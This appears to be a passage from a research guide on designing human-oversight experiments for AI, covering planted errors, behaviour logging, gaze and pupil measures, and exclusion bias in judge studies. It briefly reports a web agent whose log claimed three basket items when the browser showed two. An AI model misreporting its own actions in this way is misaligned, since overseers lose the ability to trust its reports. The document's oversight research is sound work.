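The golden questions separated good raters from poor ones more clearly than the instruction to choose Response 1 did. But with 45 people in each group, a four-point difference between the gaps is weak evidence. The wider gap may also reflect ability, which the instruction doesn't test. Someone who finds it hard to judge which answer is safer will do badly on both the golden questions and the rest.

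Golden questions also affect how hard raters work. In the paper's mathematical model, a company pays a bonus to raters who pass the test, and they choose their effort accordingly. A longer test measures effort more accurately, so a strategic rater can cut effort to just above the pass mark with little risk of failing. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of golden questions, whereas it would fall exponentially if effort were fixed. Going from 20 questions to 100 therefore leaves more than a third of the variance. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, partly because raters can learn to recognize a small set.

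### Planted suggestions in a programming tool

Planted errors can also appear while people work. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a tool that suggests the next line of code as a student types. Students press Tab to accept a suggestion. Clover occasionally plants a line that conflicts with the student's goal, such as one that subtracts one from a counter that should go up. A student who accepts the line fails the check.

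Fifty-five students in an introductory programming course had an hour to solve one problem. Those who accepted a larger share of suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail a larger share of the checks (correlation 0.73). The share of checks failed was more weakly correlated with the time students spent looking at suggestions (−0.26) and with how many of the program's tests they passed (−0.17). In a sample this small, a correlation has to be at least about 0.27 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the last two could be due to chance.

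The correlation of 0.73 is less informative than it looks, because failing a check means accepting a planted suggestion. A student who presses Tab every time will fail every check, and one who ignores every suggestion will pass them all without reading any. In signal detection terms, the result mainly reflects the criterion, which is how readily students accept suggestions in general. To measure sensitivity, which is how well they tell bad suggestions from good ones, the researchers would have to show that students rejected the planted lines more often than good ones, which requires knowing which ordinary suggestions were good.

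The weak link with performance doesn't prove that the checks failed, either. A student could accept a bad line and correct it later. Task scores were also mostly very high or very low, with 22 students passing all 26 tests and others submitting programs that didn't run. This left little variation in between for any measure to predict. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure in their data reliably captured critical engagement.

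### Experts who noticed and kept quiet

The definition of catching an error depends on the judges' task. In the study of teaching videos, the experts first rated each video alone. They then saw the AI system's scores, including the 26 planted errors, said how much they agreed with each score, and could change their own ratings. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention that some scores were deliberately false.

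The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of +0.7. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. We would expect this steady rise if the experts were evaluating the scores and found small errors hard to see.

Their final ratings would have shown almost none of this. The experts revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that experts often recognize a problem without acting on it, but an expert who spots a false score has no reason to change a sound rating, and neither does one who never looked at the AI's score. Experimenters should therefore give judges a direct way to object, such as marking the sentence they think is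 wrong. Marking the sentence also prevents a lucky objection from counting as a hit.

### When a heart-sound aid stops working

Judges may also notice a conflict with the AI and side with it anyway. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that an AI aid had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its actual accuracy from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

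The researchers had used a pilot study to make the four sets of recordings similarly difficult, but participants' accuracy with the aid fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last. When questioned afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a change.

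Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. These first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, so tiredness and harder recordings can't easily explain the decline. Yet this group ended with 52% accuracy on the last set, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Committing to an answer first had reduced over-reliance in earlier work, but it didn't here.

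The participants who answered first had evidently listened to the recordings, and some still gave up correct answers for wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell as the aid got worse, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted a system advertised as 96% accurate. A missed error can therefore come from a judge who engaged, found the right answer and abandoned it. Experimenters can identify these judges only if they record answers before and after the AI's advice.

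The last set is hard to interpret by itself. Because every recommendation in it was wrong, the researchers couldn't count false alarms, and someone who rejected all the aid's advice would have scored 100%. They also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, which may have confused people trying to use both. The middle two sets mixed right and wrong recommendations, as an oversight experiment should, and accuracy in those also fell below the unaided level.

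### A miss may show a lack of skill

A judge who can't tell a normal heart sound from an abnormal one will miss the aid's errors however closely they listen, so the planted errors need to include some that any reader would catch. A judge who finds nearly all the easy errors but few of the hard ones is more likely to lack skill than attention, while one who misses both kinds about equally often probably wasn't reading.

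As with any attention check, a judge can catch easy errors without doing the work that a hard case requires. But an engaged judge can miss a hard error, so missing one doesn't by itself show inattention. The experimenter can compare each judge's misses on hard errors with those of the attentive pilot judges. Suppose pilot judges caught 95% of the easy errors and 60% of the hard ones, while judges in the experiment catch 90% and 30%. Many judges in the experiment are then probably reading the cases without doing the harder comparisons. They may also be less skilled than the pilot judges, so the pilot should recruit from the same pool.

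### How often the errors should appear

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In the best-known demonstration, a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images of luggage for dangerous items. Cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets they missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss more than 40% of targets when they appear in 10% of images or fewer.

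Part of the reason seems to be that rare targets make people stop paying attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The evidence relies on self-reports, but it suggests that the frequency of errors can itself change *e*.

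Checking less can also be reasonable. In *Counting the Bandages*, looking up all nine lines of a draft took 27 minutes and letting an error through lost ten hours, so checking everything saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The AI reviewers checked more as the stated error rate rose. A paid judge who has seen 30 sound cases in a row may likewise decide that the next one isn't worth five minutes.

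Planting more errors solves this problem but changes the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) gave 102 students a similar search in which 10% of the screens contained a target. They also added 50 screens that gave feedback after each answer. All of the added screens contained a target for some students, and half did for the others. Both versions made students better at finding targets on the ordinary screens. Later experiments suggested that people improved because targets seemed more common, and that the benefit was largely limited to targets resembling the added ones. Judges who keep seeing misplaced quotations may therefore get better at spotting them without getting better at noticing faulty reasoning.

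Frequent errors may also make judges suspicious, so that they object to sound cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment where bursts of frequent targets improved detection but increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase in their first experiment, where false alarms stayed at about 2% or below. But the letters T and L are easy to tell apart once someone looks at them, whereas a weak argument is much easier to mistake for a false one.

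Experimenters can sensibly start by planting errors about as often as the AI system makes them in the main cases. If the system is wrong on one case in four, planted errors at a similar rate won't seem strange to judges. If it is wrong on one case in 50, experimenters have to choose between matching that rate, which is realistic but gives each judge very few errors, and planting more, which is more informative but probably overstates how well judges would do in practice. The rate should be the same for every protocol, and the planted cases shouldn't count towards the accuracy score. As with attention checks, leaving the planted errors out for a random group of judges would show whether the errors make judges more careful on the main cases.

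### What to tell the judges

Planted errors usually involve some deception. The students using Clover didn't know some suggestions were deliberately wrong, and the participants in the heart-sound trial believed the aid was highly accurate. In both studies an ethics board approved the plan in advance, and Schlicker and colleagues told all their participants the truth afterwards. This step, called debriefing, is especially important when a judge might remember a planted falsehood as a fact. It should list and correct the planted errors.

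Experimenters can often avoid outright deception by telling judges at the start that some cases contain mistakes added for research, without saying which ones or how many. However, judges who know this may look harder than they otherwise would. Pistillo and colleagues make the same point about reviewers who suspect a test, and expect such tests to overstate how many real errors people catch. Liu, Cai and colleagues disclosed in the task description that the bonus depended on a check that looked like the other questions.

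## Recording what judges do and look at

A planted error shows whether a judge objected, but not what the judge did before deciding. One judge may miss a misplaced quotation after comparing it with several others, while another may never scroll down to it. Researchers can often tell these judges apart if the experiment's software records what they do.

### What the software can record

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes an unusually full log. Its tool helps people check claims in articles that rely on data, and it records every action with a timestamp. It logs 25 types of event, including opening a tool, filtering the data, changing a chart, messaging a chat assistant and submitting a verdict. People also rate their confidence and rank the tools that helped them. Researchers can use these records to reconstruct how each person checked each claim.

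An oversight experiment could log similar events:

| Event | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a page or a debate round | The text was on the judge's screen | Whether the judge read it |
| Expanding a quotation or source | The judge asked to see that evidence | Whether the judge understood it |
| Searching the transcript | Which word or fact the judge wanted to find | What the judge concluded |
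| Running a test on a program | Which behaviour the judge checked | Whether the judge interpreted the result correctly |
| Questioning an AI adviser | Which claim the judge asked about | Whether the judge weighed the reply |
| Switching windows | The judge left the page | Where the judge went |
| Pasting text | The judge didn't type it there | Who or what wrote it |

Researchers who study AI advice often don't record what people do and look at. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews studies of how people respond to false statements from AI systems, and finds that nearly all measure whether people relied on the AI, but many don't measure whether people checked its answer. Some use people's reports of their own behaviour instead of observing it.

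A log can also reveal differences between judges that an average would hide. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered six questions with a chatbot's help and could consult other sources. Eighty-two opened sources unrelated to the AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. An engagement rate, *e*, of 0.5 could mean that every judge engages half the time, or that half the judges always engage and the rest never do. Opening a source is only a rough sign of engagement, though, since someone who already knows the answer has little reason to look it up.

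### Telling evaluation from activity

A judge can take many actions without evaluating anything. In the Teena debate, a single search for "dinner" might reveal that the isotope conversation took place at dinner, but rereading Debater B's opening argument three times can't. When classifying an action, researchers should ask whether any possible result could have given the judge a reason to change the verdict. Asking an AI adviser "Are you sure?" mostly prompts it to repeat its answer, but asking which scene a quotation comes from could expose a mistake.

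Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this problem in an early test of their web agent. One person used the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, but the browser showed only two. The person read the log and believed it. Reading the log was reasonable, but the person could have discovered the mistake only by looking at the browser.

Simple counts of activity can still be useful. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites research that linked clicks, mouse movements and keypresses to how well people did a task, and looks for similar signs of overreliance on chatbots. But such a correlation may hold only for the task on which researchers found it.

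### The share of necessary evidence opened

Researchers who study automation have a more direct measure. They work out in advance what information a person would need to verify an automated aid's advice, then calculate

verification score = necessary items opened / all necessary items

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. The software hid the tank levels, flow rates and graphs until a student clicked on them, and then showed each one for ten seconds. The log therefore recorded which readings each student had seen.

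On average, the students opened 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the 23 students followed it. During the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, these students had opened 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who later caught the error. The log therefore showed a difference in checking before there was any error to catch. However, only about six students caught the error, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

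Counting clicks alone would have been misleading in a later experiment. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguished necessary readings from those that were only useful. As the 42 students with an aid gained experience, they opened fewer of the only useful readings but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. They had apparently learned to check more efficiently. A drop in the number of quotations that judges open may also be harmless.

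### Opening the evidence and missing it

Someone can get a perfect verification score without taking the information in. When the aid in the 2012 study first gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. Of the 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it wasn't unusually hard to identify.

Time per reading separated the two groups better. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. But noticing the contradiction may have caused the extra time, so it doesn't show that these students were more attentive to begin with.

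In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had reported the same experiment in 2010. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis, for different reasons:

| What the log and the questions showed | Students |
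|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but couldn't correctly recall what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all, recalled the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis couldn't recall all the necessary readings. Manzey and colleagues describe the four students in the table as looking without seeing. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. The wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they may instead have seen the real value and later misremembered it to fit their decision to accept the diagnosis.

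An oversight experimenter can borrow this method by following a random quarter of the decisions with one factual question, such as "Where does the conversation about radioisotopes take place?" The question has to come after the decision because asking it earlier would show the judge what to look for. Like other checks, it may still make judges read later cases more carefully.

### Using the measure in a debate

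To calculate a verification score for the Teena debate, the experimenter could hide each quotation until the judge clicks on it. Someone who has read the story would list the necessary quotations in advance. Suppose these are Eddie's explanation of isotopes, the mother's question, and a line that places both at dinner. A judge who opens only the first two scores 2/3 but hasn't seen where the conversation takes place.

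The students in the life-support experiments had spent hours learning which readings mattered, but a debate judge can't know which quotation matters before reading it, so opening many unnecessary ones isn't a sign of poor checking. A judge who clicks on everything without reading it will score 1, so the score is more useful for setting an upper limit on *e*. If judges opened all the necessary evidence on 70% of decisions, and had no other way to learn what it contained, they engaged on at most 70%.

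Hiding the evidence behind clicks changes the protocol, because each click gives the judge a small reason to stop reading. An experiment that compares two protocols should hide the evidence in the same way in both. A pilot in which some judges see all the text at once would show whether the clicks reduce accuracy.

### A coding agent with hidden defects

An October 2026 programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues tested many of these records together. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short tasks. In each task, they asked an AI agent to write a function, and could then edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, but the researchers told them these checks covered only basic functionality.

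For each person, the agent wrote correct code on two tasks and code that failed the checks on two others. On the remaining two, its code contained a silent defect, a planted mistake that the checks didn't catch. This produced 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. The researchers measured oversight in three ways:

| Measure | Meaning | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully people thought they had evaluated the agent's work | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 |
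| Behavioural oversight | Visible attempts to find or assess evidence beyond the agent's first output | Inspecting code, rereading requirements, running tests, questioning the agent and revising |
| Effective oversight | Whether people found and corrected the defect | Fixed or not fixed |

In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily expose this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers classified people's tests and messages by whether they could reveal the defect, which showed how far each evaluation got.

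| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 92% |
| A check relevant to the task's requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Defect recognized | 30 | 42% |
| Defect fixed after passing through these stages | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, which brought the total to 28, or 39%.

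Counting any extra check as engagement would put *e* at 92%, while counting only fixed defects would put it at 39%. The 56% with relevant checks is closer to what engagement means, because it leaves out the 23 tasks where people only did something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code, but includes people who tried and failed. Some of these people tested for a plausible but different mistake, and others produced revealing output but didn't recognize what it meant.

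Even this figure is uncertain, because someone can read code carefully without leaving any trace in the log, and because classifying actions takes judgement. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first 75% of the time. In an oversight experiment, the people who classify the actions shouldn't know whether the judge reached the right verdict, because knowing could influence how relevant a check seems to them.

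After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, and recognition of the defect rose from 31% to 54%. The share of tasks with any extra checking stayed at about 92%, so a log that recorded only whether people checked would not have shown the improvement. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but one participant also said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap, which is a risk with any planted error.

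### Which signals went with success

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 silent-defect tasks where they left the defect unfixed.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Someone who reported being more thorough than usual had typically spent longer on the task and run the code more often. But people who generally gave high ratings weren't measurably more thorough than people who gave low ones. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on average for the one they fixed. They may have given the higher rating because they had found something, so the ratings may reflect success as well as effort.

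Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect and testing the new code. To measure only the time spent evaluating, researchers would need to stop timing when the person first recognized the defect.

Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (43%). Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement showed no such difference. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading or reasoning during the pauses, although they may have spent some of the time waiting for the agent to rewrite the code. A judge who isn't typing could be thinking hard, so researchers shouldn't treat inactivity as disengagement.

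Seeing the agent fail may have briefly made participants check more closely. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Manzey and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect in their second experiment. Students who had seen the aid fail at the start later opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others. An early planted error could therefore raise judges' engagement on the cases that follow it.

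The silent defects also varied widely in difficulty, which the pilot hadn't revealed. Only one person in 12 fixed the hardest, in a task about merging overlapping class times, while nine in 12 fixed the one involving refunds. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the hardest task and 6.1 on the refund task, so a long time could also mean that the defect was hard to find. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, so effective oversight partly measures ability. All the tasks were short, and people may check larger projects differently.

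### Asking judges to explain the recording

Judges can clear up some of the ambiguity in a log by explaining what they did. For *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) recorded how 32 trained annotators used a web page to compare pairs of AI answers. The annotators later watched replays of their own sessions and talked through their reasons. The researchers then gave AI models examples of each annotator's past judgements and had the models predict that annotator's verdicts on new pairs.

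Adding the spoken reasons to the examples improved the predictions most, while adding the interface logs often made them worse. This suggests that a long list of clicks is hard to interpret without knowing what the person was trying to do. Logs could still be useful in an oversight experiment, since the goal here was to predict preferences rather than measure engagement.

An experimenter could show each judge the recordings of two or three of their cases and ask why they opened a particular quotation or stopped reading. Judges may partly invent their explanations afterwards, but the recording limits this because a judge can't plausibly describe weighing a rebuttal that never appeared on the screen.

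### Where judges look

An eye tracker uses a camera to estimate where someone is looking. Researchers usually divide its record into fixations, when the eyes rest on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. In a debate, the record could show whether and for how long a judge looked at a rebuttal, and whether the judge looked back and forth between two quotations.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze with smart glasses. Across all participants, people made 147 fixations per minute on tasks where they corrected the silent defect and 167 on tasks where they missed it. But the 16 people who corrected one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded, so the overall pattern may have reflected differences between people. Fixation rates also don't show what a person was looking at, so time spent on the decisive line would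 probably be a more useful measure.

Looking at something doesn't ensure that a person notices it, as Drew and colleagues showed in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). They asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last scan, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty didn't report seeing it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

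The radiologists may have been fully engaged with the task they were given, which was to look for nodules, not gorillas. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews this kind of failure, including studies where the unexpected object mattered clinically, such as a large breast mass. The life-support experiments are closer to oversight, because the students who looked at readings without taking them in had opened those readings to check the aid's diagnosis.

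Gaze data is therefore better at ruling out attention than confirming it. If an accurate tracker shows that a judge never looked at the dinner scene, the judge can't have read it, but a judge who did look may still have missed its significance.

### What pupil size and heart activity can show

Pupils widen slightly when people do demanding mental work. Researchers measure the change from a baseline taken just before each task, because resting pupil size varies with age, lighting and other factors.

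van der Wel and van Steenbergen (2018), in *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks*, reviewed experiments in which people had to update their memory, switch between tasks or resist an automatic response. Pupils usually widened more on harder versions. This doesn't show whether they were responding to the difficulty or to the effort people put in, because people normally try harder when a task demands more. Wide pupils could therefore mean that a case was difficult, that the judge was trying hard, or both.

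Pupil size doesn't always keep rising with difficulty. When people had to remember more digits than they could manage, their pupils stopped widening or shrank. Small pupils might therefore mean that a debate was easy, or that it was so hard the judge gave up.

According to the review, the best evidence that pupil size reflects effort comes from comparisons within the same person. In one eye-movement task, for example, people responded faster on trials where their pupils had widened more beforehand. Comparisons between people have given conflicting results. More intelligent people's pupils dilated less in a study of arithmetic but more in a study of analogies. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen conclude that pupil size can measure effort indirectly, but only in well-controlled laboratory conditions. Pupils also respond to light, so they change size when a judge moves from a bright page to a dark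 one, whatever the judge is thinking.

Payment can help separate effort from difficulty because it can change how hard people try without changing the task. *Cognitive effort investment* combined self-reports, behaviour, brain activity and pupil size in two tasks. Most of the measures changed with difficulty but hardly changed with the payoff. In a memory task, pupil size didn't clearly change even with difficulty. The payoffs may not have changed how hard people tried, but the result gives little reason to expect these measures to detect a judge who has chosen to make little effort.

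Heart measures did no better in the programming experiment, where Dissanayake and colleagues found no reliable differences in heart activity or breathing between tasks with and without defects, or between defects that people fixed and those they missed. Physiological arousal mostly declined as people settled into the session. However, the researchers averaged over whole tasks, so they could have missed brief changes when someone noticed a problem.

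### Choosing records for a remote study

Most oversight experiments recruit people who work at home on their own computers, so the experimenter can't control the lighting or fit a sensor. The ratings below are rough and apply when the experimenter already has a web page for the judging task.

| Record | Cost | Intrusiveness | Value for measuring engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages and evidence opened | Low | Low | High, mainly for showing what a judge can't have read |
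| Searches, tests and questions | Low to record, high to classify | Low | High if researchers classify which actions could change the verdict |
| Factual question after a decision | Low | Moderate | High for telling whether the judge took in what was on the screen |
| Window switches and pasted text | Low | Moderate | Moderate, mainly for spotting breaks and outside help |
| Typing and mouse movement | Low | Moderate | Low without other records |
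| Screen recording with the judge's explanation | High | High | High, but practical for only a few cases |
| Gaze from a webcam | Moderate | High | Moderate for large areas, low for single lines |
| Pupil size and heart activity | High | High | Low outside a laboratory |

Webcam eye tracking may be too imprecise to identify the sentence a judge is reading. An error of three degrees is about three centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away, or several lines of text. Experimenters can learn nearly as much by showing each debate round on a separate page, which doesn't require filming anyone's face.

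The rest of the budget is usually better spent on classifying what judges did. If 50 judges each decide 20 cases, there are 1,000 decisions to classify. At three minutes to read the actions behind each decision, classifying them all would take 50 hours. A random sample of 200 would take ten hours. If judges made relevant checks on half of the sampled decisions, the estimate for all 1,000 would be roughly 43% to 57%. The sample should include the same number of decisions from each protocol, and some from every judge.

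Experimenters should tell judges what the software records and collect keystrokes only on the study's own page, since wider recording could capture passwords or private messages. Screen recordings carry the same risk, so judges need a way to pause them.

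## Testing the measures and deciding whom to exclude

Almost every measure of effort also varies with how hard the case is. Before relying on one, an experimenter can run a pilot that varies difficulty and motivation separately to see which affects the measure.

### Crossing difficulty with motivation

The pilot needs easy and hard cases, and judges with ordinary and extra motivation. Versions of the Teena debate with and without a quotation that mentions the dinner table could serve as the two kinds of case. They should be equally long, or judges will spend more time on the hard version just because there is more to read. Every judge can see both kinds of case, but it is better to give each judge only one level of motivation, because someone who has just worked for a bonus may try less hard once it is gone.

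Experimenters can raise judges' motivation by paying a bonus for each correct answer or by telling them they will have to explain one randomly chosen decision on a video call. Changing the time limit is less suitable because a limit also stops willing judges from finishing.

The hypothetical scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Easy, ordinary pay | Hard, ordinary pay | Easy, bonus | Hard, bonus |
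|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks effort | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Tracks difficulty | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Tracks both | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

A good measure of effort rises with the bonus on both easy and hard cases, while a measure of difficulty doesn't change with the bonus. If a measure depends on both effort and difficulty, the same score could come from an ordinary judge on a hard case or a motivated judge on an easy one, so the measure is only useful for comparing judges on the same cases.

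Real results will be harder to interpret because judges may work harder on a hard case or give up on it. Even a perfect measure would then differ between easy and hard cases. To check whether difficulty affects the measure even when effort doesn't change, the experimenter can ask a few supervised judges to follow a fixed routine on every case, such as opening each quotation and writing down which scene it comes from. If the measure still rises on hard cases, it probably reflects the demands of the case rather than a choice to try harder.

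If no measure changes with the bonus, the bonus may not have motivated anyone, so it is worth testing several measures in the same pilot. If judges offered a bonus open more of the necessary evidence but their effort ratings stay the same, the problem is more likely to be the ratings than the bonus.

The pilot also needs more judges than it would if all decisions were independent. Suppose 60 judges decide 12 cases each, half of the judges are offered a bonus, and the share of decisions with a relevant check is 50% without the bonus and 65% with it. With 720 independent decisions, the standard error of that difference would be about 3.6 percentage points. But some judges check almost everything and others almost nothing. If a fifth of the variation is between judges, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the 15-point difference is only just statistically significant. Adding judges reduces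 this error much faster than giving each judge more cases.

### More effort without more accuracy

An experiment with very large bonuses suggests that researchers can wrongly reject a good measure if they validate it by checking whether judges who score higher on it are more often right. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), gave 1,236 students in Nairobi short problems that people often get wrong, such as estimating the chance that someone with a positive mammogram has cancer. Some students could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a right answer, while others could earn $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

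Students took about 40% longer with the larger bonus, but in five of the six tasks their error rates did not change detectably. Depending on the task, the data rule out improvements larger than 3 to 18 percentage points. A group of 68 economists and students of experimental economics had predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by an average of 25% over the smaller one.

The exception was a pair of trick questions, where the obvious answer is wrong but a little thought is enough to correct it. Enke and colleagues suggest that the other problems required an understanding that many students didn't have, however long they thought. A pilot for an oversight experiment should therefore include some cases where effort almost guarantees success, such as easy planted errors. Accuracy on those cases should rise with motivation even if accuracy on the hard ones doesn't.

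This experiment is limited as evidence about effort because the researchers measured effort by response time. The students may have thought harder, or they may have reread an answer they had already settled on because so much money depended on it. The result shows that motivation can change how long people spend on the same task, but not that the extra time went into useful thinking.

The experiment also suggests that ordinary bonuses may be too small for a pilot. Students took virtually the same time to respond with the smaller bonus, $1.30, as with no bonus, even though $1.30 was worth roughly $23.50 at American prices. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two bonuses, because every student did the unpaid questions first. Still, researchers who offer judges a few extra cents in a pilot and find no change learn little about their measures.

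### Offloading Score and time pressure

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures of how much of a task people hand over to AI by changing people's circumstances, though it varied only one of the two factors. Forty freelance programmers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Earlier research had found that people rely more on tools under time pressure, so a valid measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group.

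The researchers recorded each person's screen, clicks and keystrokes, and software turned the recordings into a list of steps. An AI model then replaced every AI-assisted step with the steps a typical person would have needed without AI. The score is the share of steps saved:

offloading score = (*m* − *n*) / *m*

where *n* is the number of steps the person took and *m* is the estimated number without AI. Someone who took 150 steps on a task that would have needed 250 scores 0.4.

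| Measure | One hour | Four hours | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of steps that used AI | 16.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| Share of the code that came from AI | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

The number of exchanges with the AI and the share of time spent using it did not clearly differ between the groups either. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that their score is more sensitive than existing measures, but the evidence for this is thin. The share of code from AI almost tripled under time pressure, and the difference narrowly missed significance. With 20 people in each group, its *p*-value of 0.072 is not far from the score's 0.018. The share of steps that used AI, which the researchers report only as a description of their data, separated the groups nearly as well and requires no estimate of what people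 would have done alone.

The flat workload scores are a reason for caution when using the NASA-TLX to compare groups. A one-hour deadline ought to feel more demanding than a four-hour one, but each programmer worked under only one of them, and some with the shorter deadline may have kept their workload down by giving more of the work to the AI.

The study can't show whether the score changes with effort, because a programmer with one hour may work as hard as possible and still hand over more of the task. The researchers acknowledge that time pressure was the only factor they used to validate the score. Varying task difficulty as well would show whether the score also rises when people don't know how to do something.

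The researchers asked participants ten questions about how their finished programs worked, and expected people who had offloaded more to know less. Across all participants the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.44 after the researchers excluded 11 people who had fairly high offloading scores but still understood their programs well. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, so there may be a real difference between using AI to learn and using it to avoid work. But removing people who contradict a pattern will always make the pattern look stronger.

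### How dropping judges creates a false effect

Excluding people for poor effort can create a spurious effect, just as excluding them for inconvenient results can, even though it sounds more principled. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns 200 judges to two equally good protocols. In each group of 100, half the judges are diligent and get 80% of cases right, and half are hurried and get 60% right, so both groups average 70%.

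One of the protocols is more tiring, and half of its hurried judges fail an attention check near the end. The experimenter drops these 25 people. The remaining 50 diligent and 25 hurried judges score

(50 × 80% + 25 × 60%) / 75 = 73.3%

Nobody fails in the other group, so it stays at 70%. The tiring protocol now appears to be 3.3 points better because it caused some of the weaker judges to fail and be excluded from the analysis. A larger experiment would only make this false result look more certain.

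Excluding judges who fail a check given after treatment begins can cause what statisticians call post-treatment bias. The experimenter then compares people who passed under one protocol with people who passed under another, and these may be different kinds of people.

The mistake is common. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) examined 75 articles reporting experiments in three leading political science journals. In 46.7% of the articles, researchers had adjusted for a variable that the treatment could have affected, or selected cases based on one. About a quarter of the 75 articles had dropped cases based on such a variable.

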